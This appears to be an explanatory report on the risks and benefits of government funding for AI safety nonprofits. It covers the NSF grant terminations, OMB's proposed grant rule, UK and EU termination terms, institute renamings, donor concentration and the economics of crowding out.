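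A research nonprofit can usually avoid the worst conflicts of interest by turning down grants only from the agency it evaluates. An organisation that rates UK AISI, for example, could still take money from NSF.

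## What happens to grants when political priorities change?

In April and May 2025, NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants, mostly because their subjects no longer fitted the government's priorities. NSF could do this even if the grantee had broken no rules. OMB, the White House budget office, wants to make such terminations easier, but Congress has blocked its plan until 11 December 2026. UK funders can also end a grant early, though they normally give notice. The European Commission can do so only for reasons listed in the grant agreement.

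### The 2025 terminations

On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, including those on DEI and misinformation. It sent short notices in batches over several weeks, which took effect immediately, and it did not accept appeals. The cancelled grants had originally been worth more than $1 billion in total, but the loss was smaller because grantees had already spent part of the money. NSF's education programmes lost the most, since many of them tried to bring under-represented groups into science.

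NSF has recently made roughly 10,000 awards a year. If a typical award lasts three years, NSF had about 30,000 running and cancelled about 5% of them. The risk varied greatly by topic, and a project on recruiting women into engineering was far more likely to be cancelled than one on the mathematics of neural networks.

The same was true within AI research. NSF said it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to restrict Americans' free speech, and cancelled grants on the subject. Research on fairness, which examines whether AI systems treat groups of people differently, was also at risk because it uses much of the same vocabulary as DEI. Technical safety research was not a stated target, and three months later the White House's AI Action Plan called for more work on interpretability and control. NSF's list of terminated awards doesn't identify AI safety projects,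 so it can't be used to reliably count how many were cancelled.

A nonprofit with a subaward from a university can also lose money because of a political dispute between the university and the government, even if the dispute has nothing to do with the nonprofit's research. In summer 2025, NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, worth roughly $108 million, after the government accused the university of tolerating antisemitism. In August, a judge ordered NSF to restore them.

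Most known grant restorations came through the courts. In June 2025, a federal judge ordered NSF and other agencies to reinstate grants to University of California researchers. The order restored roughly a hundred NSF awards but did not cover nonprofits or other universities.

### The legal basis, and the Supreme Court's order

Under the original Uniform Guidance of 2013, an agency could end a grant on its own initiative only if the grantee had broken the terms. OMB widened that power in 2020 and again in 2024 to also let agencies end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) reports that NSF has included a similar clause in its general grant conditions since at least November 2020. So grantees had agreed to the clause, but few had reason to worry about it because, according to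 the National Law Review (2026), no administration had used the new power before 2025.

The courts have not settled whose priorities count. An applicant has to explain how its project serves the agency's goals, and the agency selects projects partly on that basis. If a new administration then adopts different goals, it is debatable whether the project "no longer" serves the programme's goals or whether the government has changed the test after selecting it. A judge raised this problem in May 2026 in New Jersey's case against OMB.

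A grantee may struggle to get a terminated grant back even if it has a good argument that the termination was unlawful. In June 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that NIH had unlawfully terminated hundreds of research grants and ordered it to restore them. On 21 August, the Supreme Court suspended most of that order by five votes to four. The majority thought ordinary federal courts probably couldn't make an agency keep paying grants, because that amounts to enforcing a financial agreement. Such claims belong in the US Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can't order an agency to resume a project.

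A different majority of the justices left in place the ruling against NIH's underlying policy documents. A grantee may therefore have to challenge the policy in one court and claim its money in another. The order was interim, but lower courts have to give it weight in similar cases.

Grantees can still win cases about conditions and policies in the ordinary courts. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN and L4GG Comments on OMB Regulation on FFA* (2026) describes an injunction of 29 June 2026 that stopped OMB and nine agencies from adding the administration's conditions on DEI and gender to grants. The network wrote to oppose OMB's planned regulation, which contains similar conditions.

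Suppose NSF terminates the invented nonprofit's $690,000 grant after six months, having paid for the work so far. The nonprofit probably can't claim all of the remaining $345,000, because it hasn't done the rest of the work. Its best claim is for costs it could not avoid, such as three months of salaries for the project's researchers while it finds other money or gives them notice. Those salaries would come to $110,000, or 22% of its reserves.

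If a lawsuit cost $150,000, the nonprofit would lose money even if it recovered the full $110,000. Its case might also be dismissed at the outset, because some judges of the Court of Federal Claims have held that they can't enforce an agreement as a contract unless the government gets something in return, which it doesn't under a grant. The nonprofit would do better to join a case brought by an association or a large university, and to plan on recovering nothing.

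### Executive Order 14332 and OMB's proposal

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, on oversight of federal grants. The order required agencies to have senior appointees review new discretionary grants, meaning those for which the agency chooses the recipients instead of following a formula set by law. Nearly all research grants are discretionary. The order also directed the Office of Management and Budget to revise the Uniform Guidance so that agencies could terminate these grants for convenience.

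The Office of Management and Budget (2026) published its rewrite on 29 May 2026, together with 41 agencies. The main changes for a research nonprofit would be:

| | Current rules | OMB's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects | Agencies usually rely heavily on expert reviewers | Senior appointees also review awards and must use their own judgment |
| Ending a grant | The agency can end one that no longer serves its goals or priorities | The agency can end one whenever this is in its interest |
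| Pausing a grant | Mainly a penalty for breaking the rules | The agency can pause work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree |
| Appeals within the agency | Available to grantees accused of breaking the rules; their scope in other cases is disputed | Only for grantees accused of breaking the rules |
| Fixed-amount awards | Allowed | Ended, unless a law specifically allows them |

The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) says that, under the proposed rule, appointees reviewing discretionary awards would have to check that they "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", where this applies. That could help some AI safety projects. An appointee who had read the AI Action Plan might favour a study of how to control AI agents over a higher-rated study of bias in hiring software. But the President's priorities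 can change during a grant. A three-year project that begins in 2027 would still be running when the next president takes office in January 2029.

OMB would judge an award against the agency's priorities on the day of termination. This would largely remove the argument that a grantee should be judged by the priorities in place when it won the award. The agency would have to give a brief reason beyond citing its power to terminate, but it would not have to provide a detailed analysis or a minimum period of notice.

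Pausing a grant could hurt a small nonprofit almost as much as terminating it. The hypothetical project costs about $66,700 a month. If NSF paused the grant for 90 days and refused to pay for that period, keeping the team together would use up about $200,000, or 40% of the nonprofit's reserves. NSF could still terminate the grant at the end of the pause.

OMB also proposes limits on issue advocacy, public messaging and some foreign collaborations. According to a separate National Law Review article, spending on conferences, publications and memberships would face tighter rules, and some would need advance approval. A researcher might have to ask before using grant money to present results at a machine learning conference. An organisation that passes on a subaward would also have to ensure that the recipient does not seriously damage the government's reputation. This could worry a nonprofit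 that studies AI under a subaward from a university and publishes criticism of how the government tests AI models.

#### Projects that belong to a fiscal sponsor

Many new AI safety groups are not yet charities and work through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles the accounts for them. If a sponsored group is a separate legal entity, OMB's proposal could require the sponsor to treat federal grant money it passes on to the group as a subaward or a contract. A group that is legally a project inside the charity should be less affected.

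For a separate group, this could mean more reporting and monitoring, and less overhead for the sponsor. Suppose a sponsor holds a grant with $300,000 in direct costs for a group's research. If it treats the work as its own, it receives $45,000 at the 15% overhead rate. If it has to treat the $300,000 as a subaward, only the first $50,000 counts toward the overhead base, so it receives $7,500. Some sponsors might decide that federal grants are no longer worth administering.

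#### The administration's reasons

OMB argues that grants are public money and should serve purposes the public supports. It says agencies spent too much on DEI and other left-wing causes between 2021 and 2024, and did too little to monitor how grantees used the money. It points out that the government has long been able to end contracts for convenience. It also says fixed-amount awards are harder to oversee because agencies don't routinely check what the work cost.

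There is a reasonable argument for giving elected leaders influence over research grants. Voters can remove a president but not a panel of academic reviewers, and a new government may not want to spend years paying for research it considers useless. Expert reviewers are also quite fallible, as their low rate of agreement shows.

Some of OMB's evidence is weak, however. It cites a 2024 Senate committee report as finding that more than 10% of a sample of over 3,000 NSF grants, worth more than $2 billion, went to questionable projects. But 10% of 3,000 is only 300 grants, which would average nearly $7 million each, far more than a normal NSF grant. More likely, the committee's Republican staff had identified over 3,000 questionable grants, more than 10% of all those they examined. They relied partly on keyword searches, which can pick up projects that merely use a suspect word.

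#### The objections

The proposal attracted more than 50,000 comments, most of them hostile, according to *Senate Spending Bill Would Temporarily Block OMB's Federal Grants Overhaul* (2026) by ACE, an association of American universities and colleges. Organised campaigns can produce large numbers of comments, so the total is weak evidence that the critics are right.

The strongest objection is constitutional. Congress decides what federal money is for, and critics argue that a president who can cancel any grant in the government's "interest" can override that decision. According to ACE's *Congressional Comments to OMB on Proposed Rule* (2026), Senator Chuck Schumer and 46 colleagues told OMB that it was exceeding its authority and giving presidents a way to punish political rivals. OMB replies that it would use the power only as far as the law permits, and that Congress usually leaves agencies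 free to choose which projects to fund.

The comparison with contracts is also imperfect because agencies can generally buy whatever they need for their work but can give grants only where Congress has authorised them to. The law OMB mainly relies on requires it to direct the executive branch's financial management. The Congressional Research Service found no federal court decision on whether this law also lets OMB bind organisations outside the government, so a final rule would almost certainly face a lawsuit.

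House Democrats objected that the rule would take away grantees' right to a hearing before termination and leave them to pay for expensive litigation instead. This problem is worse for a ten-person nonprofit than for a university with its own lawyers. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, warned that the rule could politicise grants and harm biomedical research, according to Talking Points Memo's *Congress May Actually Try to Put a (Temporary) Limit*.

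### Where the proposal stands

OMB planned to put the rule into effect on 1 October 2026. Congress stopped it with a clause in a temporary funding law, which the House passed by 370 votes to 48 and the Senate by 90 to 6, according to Independent Sector (2026), an association of nonprofits and foundations. The president signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

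In the draft published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the clause (section 157) bars OMB from issuing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. OMB can issue the rule after that date unless Congress extends the block.

The block doesn't stop agencies from terminating grants under clauses already in the grant agreements, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) points out. It also may not stop individual agencies from copying parts of OMB's proposal into their own policies. AIBS, a biologists' association campaigning against the rule, reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that some are doing so, and that research and nonprofit groups asked Congress in November to intervene. NSF, however, read thousands of comments and then removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal from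 its draft grant guide.

The November elections made an extension more likely in the long run because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Rosa DeLauro, who is expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee, has insisted that any final spending deal block the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). But any deal will need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

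On 30 November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another temporary funding law as apparently inevitable. OMB has asked for one that lasts until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). As of 3 December 2026, it was unclear whether Congress would carry section 157 into that law. If it doesn't, OMB could issue the rule before the new Congress meets.

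An extension wouldn't remove the risk of termination. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) argues that the limits Congress put in its 2026 spending laws covered too few programmes, and that the administration often ignored limits that courts could not enforce. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, but a nonprofit still should not rely on a supportive sentence in a committee report to protect its grant.

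### How termination clauses differ

American grantees face the greatest risk of sudden termination, but British ones are not safe from a change of policy.

| Funder | Can it end a grant if the grantee has broken no rule? | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|
| UK government departments | Yes | About three months |
| UKRI | Yes | "Reasonable" notice, plus payment for commitments the grantee can't avoid |
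| European Commission, under Horizon Europe | Only for reasons listed in the grant agreement | 30 days for the grantee to respond |
| NSF | Yes, if the grant no longer serves its goals or priorities | No fixed period |

The first row describes the UK government's model grant agreement. Departments adapt it for their own use, so the notice period in an Alignment Project grantee's agreement may differ and is worth checking. With the 20% overhead option, the invented nonprofit's award would pay about $57,300 a month. Three months of paid notice would therefore be worth about $172,000, more than enough to cover the project's salaries while the nonprofit looked for another funder.

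British funders do use these powers, as UKRI did in 2021. The government cut its overseas aid budget that year, which also pays for some research, and left UKRI £120 million short of what it had already promised to grantees. Universities had to cut back, delay or end projects even though the grantees had done nothing wrong.

Under Horizon Europe, the Commission can end a grant for reasons such as a serious breach, insolvency or a change that makes the project impossible. It has no general right to cancel a project because a new commissioner objects to its subject. Before ending a grant, it must explain why and consider the grantee's reply. Political change in the EU mostly affects the next round of topics, so a nonprofit is more likely to find nothing suitable to apply for than to lose a grant it already has.

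### Two institutes change their names

Governments can also redirect AI safety money without cancelling anything. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks, fraud, child abuse and the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI.

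The institute kept its staff and continued to test the leading AI models, and its grants changed only partly. The Challenge Fund, which opened a month later, was mainly about security, but the much larger Alignment Project, which followed in July, was closer to the traditional concerns of AI safety researchers. In the institute's first year under its new name, groups working on loss of control over AI benefited, while groups working on discrimination had less funding to apply for.

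In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to focus on demonstrable dangers, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign AI systems. It was also to resist what the administration considered excessive foreign regulation of American companies.

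Signs of the change appeared before the institute was renamed. Its first director left in February, and in March NIST removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with the institute's research partners. But the institute stayed within NIST and continued to test models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. It also bought biological evaluations from SecureBio, whose work fitted the new priorities.

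A nonprofit can sometimes adapt by describing the same research differently. A study of hidden triggers in AI models, for example, can honestly be described as either safety or security research. But this doesn't work for every subject. A group that studies bias in medical AI couldn't present its work as weapons research without risking a false statement to the funder.

### When public alarm brings money

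Political change can also create funding. In 2023, as public concern grew after the release of ChatGPT, the UK government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became UK AISI. The US administration has asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget.

Very little of this money has to go to nonprofits. A government worried about AI may instead hire its own scientists, buy computers or pay a defence company. UK AISI dropped its plan for a second Alignment Project round in the same year its budget grew.

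Alarmed governments also tend to fund work on whichever danger is in the news. After a serious AI-assisted cyber-attack, ministers would probably want better cyber defences within months, and a nonprofit doing slow theoretical work on alignment might get nothing. Even a nonprofit with a suitable project would have to wait for officials to design a programme, invite proposals and choose the winners, and by then the government's priorities might have changed again.

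### Private donors change course too

A private donor can change priorities without an election, a public consultation or a court case. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Organisations in those areas had to look for other donors, and few were of comparable size. The FTX Future Fund collapsed even more abruptly.

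However, private money is usually safer once the nonprofit has it. Donors often pay a grant in one or a few large instalments, so if they lose interest, it mostly affects the next grant. If a foundation had paid the invented nonprofit $690,000 at the start of the year and lost interest in June, the nonprofit could normally finish the project. If the government had been paying the same grant monthly, it would still hold half of the money. FTX was the exception, because its bankruptcy put at risk money that grantees had already received.

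Losing a large donor can eventually do more damage than losing a government grant. If a foundation that provided $1.2 million of a nonprofit's $2.0 million budget did not renew, the nonprofit would lose 60% of its income. A cancelled NSF grant with $345,000 unpaid would cost it 17%. But the foundation would probably give several months' warning, whereas NSF gave none when it cancelled grants in 2025. The nonprofit therefore mainly needs cash in the bank to withstand a cancelled government grant, and time to find another donor if it loses its main one.

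## Does public money make a nonprofit less dependent on its donors?

Public money makes most AI safety nonprofits only slightly less dependent on donors, because it supplies a small part of their income. LawZero is a large exception, but it may now depend on two governments instead. A grant protects a nonprofit against losing a donor only if it's large enough to matter, doesn't rely on the same donors, and doesn't lead the nonprofit to raise less money elsewhere.

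### How much comes from governments

METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI work with governments but rely mainly on donations. METR lists UK AISI among its supporters and gets "a small part" of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. Contributions made up 99.7% of its $13.6 million revenue in 2024, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax filing, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The US tax form counts government grants as contributions, so the exact share of METR's revenue that comes from governments is unclear.

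METR has also found private donors outside the usual AI safety group. They include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which built their endowments long before the AI boom. At the end of 2024, METR had net assets of $5.4 million, about eight months of spending at that year's rate. Public money could still be unusually valuable to METR because it can't accept gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. That rules out much of the new wealth from Anthropic's listing.

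Epoch AI depends far more on one donor. Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of the $50 million in donations whose amounts are listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has also consulted for the EU AI Office, ARIA and UK AISI's parent department, but doesn't publish the fees.

Most of the over $30 million announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* seems to have come from one donor, although FAR.AI argued there that diversified funding made it more resilient. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies a grant record, lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $28.7 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year. An equal share of the EU weapons contract would bring FAR.AI about $115,000 a year, roughly 1% of the annual grant. Government work may not bring in much more in future, since FAR.AI's consulting policy, described in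 *We are committed to transparency*, is to offer public bodies discounts and sometimes work for them free. The same policy limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of revenue.

LawZero is a much larger example of public funding. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. After an earlier grant from the Gates Foundation, LawZero put its total fundraising at just over US$35 million. At an assumed 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the full C$300 million is worth about US$216 million. If LawZero receives all of it and the earlier money was private, governments will have supplied about 86% of the combined total.

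Funding from Canada and Germany makes LawZero less dependent on donors but more dependent on governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero has said it is a nonprofit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures". That will be harder to claim if two governments pay for most of its work. Two government funders are better than one, because an election in Canada wouldn't directly affect the German half of the funding.

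Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has turned to investors. It announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, because as a nonprofit it would struggle to meet demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It named no government funder, but it hasn't entirely left the field's usual donors. One investor, Macroscopic, also funds AI safety nonprofits, and philanthropy will still support some of Apollo's research.

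Some organisations have avoided public money to protect their independence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has described its work as "funded solely" by philanthropic organisations and individuals. IAPS's *Governance* lists intellectual independence as a core value and rules out money that might compromise it. But IAPS may have changed its position, because a March 2026 check by Longterm Wiki found "allied government" among its funders. GovAI, an AI governance research group, also named only private funders in its *Conflict of interest*, with most of its money coming from Open Philanthropy. It has since joined FAR.AI's EU contract as a subcontractor.

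### When both sources fail together

A second source of income helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose the invented nonprofit gets half of its $2.0 million from donors and half from government, and each half has a 10% chance of disappearing in a given year. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance of losing both halves in the same year is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

If the two funding sources are related, the chance of losing both is p² + rp(1 − p), where p is the 10% chance of losing each source and r is the correlation between the losses. r ranges from 0 for unrelated sources to 1 for sources that always fail together.

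| Income | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 10% | 10% |
| Two unrelated sources | 1% | 19% |
| Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two sources that always fail together | 10% | 10% |

The average loss is $200,000 a year in every row. With two unrelated sources, the nonprofit is almost twice as likely to have a bad year but much less likely to lose all its income. This is a good trade, because its $500,000 reserves would last six months if it lost half its income but three if it lost all of it. A correlation of 0.5 between the sources halves the protection against losing all its income.

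For AI safety nonprofits, the correlation between private donations and public grants is probably well above zero. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the budget for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The AI Security Institute lists Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the Alignment Project's funders, and both also give directly to nonprofits. If funders like these lost interest in alignment, a nonprofit's donations and its next public grant could both shrink.

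Overhead that the grant doesn't cover makes the nonprofit depend on its donors more directly. Suppose NSF is paying the invented nonprofit $690,000 for its project, and its donors stop giving at the start of the year. The grant covers only $90,000 of the organisation's $500,000 overhead. If the nonprofit couldn't cut its rent and administration that year, it would have to find the other $410,000 itself. Its reserves would be just enough, but only if it immediately stopped paying everyone who wasn't working on the project.

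The grant would still help, because the nonprofit would otherwise run out of money in three months. With the grant, it could finish one project and have a year to find new donors. But it couldn't use the money to save its other projects, and its weakened finances might count against it when it applied for another grant.

### Does a grant drive other money away?

Economists call it "crowding out" when government money causes private giving to fall. In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much a charity has to spend. If the government gives it $100,000 from their taxes, they give $100,000 less. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains why this theory is too simple. Many people give partly because they enjoy giving or want others to see them as generous, and a tax payment doesn't offer either benefit.

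Donors' response to government grants is hard to measure because the same event can increase both kinds of funding. After an earthquake, for example, governments and donors both give more to the Red Cross, which can make it look as if grants attract donations. An early study by the economist Abigail Payne tried to correct for this and found that private giving fell by about half the value of the grants.

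Later work found a larger effect with a different cause. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, used data on more than 8,000 US charities and estimated that crowding out was about 72%. NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011) breaks down what happened for each $1,000 in government grants:

- Donors gave $41 more, before counting any change in fundraising.
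- Charities cut their fundraising spending by $141.
- Each dollar of fundraising had brought in more than $5, so this cut cost the charities about $757 in donations.

Overall, charities lost about $716 in donations for every $1,000 they received in grants. Andreoni thinks many charities set a fundraising target for the year and stop once they reach it, even when spending another dollar on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. This fits an earlier study of arts and social service organisations, *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2003), which also found that grants led to significant cuts in fundraising.

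Across more than 13,000 Canadian charities, each dollar of government grants displaced nearly a dollar of private funding. Reduced fundraising by the charities accounted for 64% of that loss. People who gave directly gave more when a charity won a grant, while income from events such as gala dinners fell. Grants also displaced some money from other charities, mostly foundations, which is worrying for AI safety nonprofits because they get most of their money from foundations and large donors rather than galas.

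The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the UK. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied over 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants of more than £60,000. They compared charities whose applications had received similar scores but different decisions, which is a fairer test than comparing grantees with everyone else. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, and the increase lasted well beyond the year of the award. Grants also appeared to attract other money, most clearly at charities with incomes below £1 million.

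An AI safety grant is more like the lottery grants than like routine funding for social services. The nonprofit competes for it by proposing a distinct new project, and winning may persuade donors that its work is good. LawZero may be an example. Canada signed a letter of intent to support it in February 2026, as it was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). Germany made its commitment seven months later. Canada's support may have encouraged Germany, but Bengio's reputation could have attracted both.

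If the US average applied to the hypothetical nonprofit, a $690,000 grant would reduce its donations by about $494,000, leaving it with only $196,000 more income. Its fundraising spending would also fall by $97,000, which is probably more than a ten-person organisation with a few large donors spends on fundraising in total. The average is therefore a poor forecast, but a grant could still reduce donations by taking time away from fundraising. If the director did all 355 hours of administration estimated for a first NSF grant, she would lose about a fifth of her working year, including time for meeting donors.

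A nonprofit can avoid much of this loss by continuing to raise money after it wins a grant. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could instead require charities to match part of a grant with new donations. This might reduce crowding out, but it would make the public money depend on donors, so a nonprofit could lose both kinds of income if its donors withdrew.

### Are nonprofits with more varied income safer?

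In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, nonprofit researchers Hager and Hung give the arguments for and against diversifying revenue. A nonprofit that gets all its money from government contracts may not survive losing them, while one that gets half from private grants has a better chance. But a new source can be riskier than the one a nonprofit already has, just as mutual funds, which depend on the market, are riskier than a slow-growing savings account.

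The same researchers combined the results of 40 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health*. They found a small but statistically significant positive link between varied income and financial health. A single grant is therefore unlikely to improve a nonprofit's finances much just by diversifying its income.

Other studies are less encouraging. Investment theory predicts that diversification makes income steadier but lower on average. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tested this on nonprofits and concluded that the relationship "should not be taken for granted". *Revenue composition and financial health* examined 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their finances. These organisations may be a special case, because disasters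 make both their income and costs unpredictable.

Researchers often measure concentration by squaring each source's share of income and adding the results. A score of 1 means all the money comes from one source. If the invented nonprofit gets $690,000 from NSF and the other $1.31 million from donors, it scores about 0.55, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two sources. Losing its donors would still nearly exhaust its reserves, even though that score looks safe.

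The score also depends on how a study defines a source. If it counts all contributions as one source, METR scores 0.99 on its 2024 accounts, even though it has many separate donors. Epoch depends heavily on Coefficient but could look more diversified because it also earns consulting fees. A nonprofit would learn more by asking which of its funders could withdraw for the same reason.

### Who chooses the research?

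Government grants often fund shorter projects than a nonprofit's main donor does. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's programme gave ten projects C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). UK AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants also lasted at most a year, while FAR.AI's large private grant lasts three years.

A nonprofit that relied on one-year grants would have to favour questions it could answer quickly. It might test a method on today's models and never find out whether it works on the next generation. However, some public grants last longer. For example, projects funded by NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme could last up to four years.

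Governments also choose subjects in advance, as the EU does with Horizon Europe topics and UK AISI did with the Challenge Fund's focus on security. For a small nonprofit, taking a government grant mostly replaces one funder's priorities with another's. The example project would take up 40% of the organisation's work, so its researchers would have to put off other work.

LawZero had more freedom because governments funded a research plan it had already made. The public money will probably affect where LawZero works more than what it studies. It plans to open an office in Berlin and build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies. German and Canadian ministers described the funding as a way to strengthen their countries' sovereignty in AI.

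Public calls can widen the field by attracting people who have never worked in it. The AI Security Institute chose Alignment Project winners in subjects including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Economists from Yale and MIT are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences and when it should remember or forget what it has learned. Stanford physicists are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

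This is fairly good evidence that an open call can bring in new ideas. It is weaker evidence for government funding in particular, because companies and philanthropies paid for part of the programme and a private funder could run a similar competition. Some of the winners might have studied AI even without a grant. The field gains from having more economists and physicists, but a small nonprofit now has to compete with them for the same awards.
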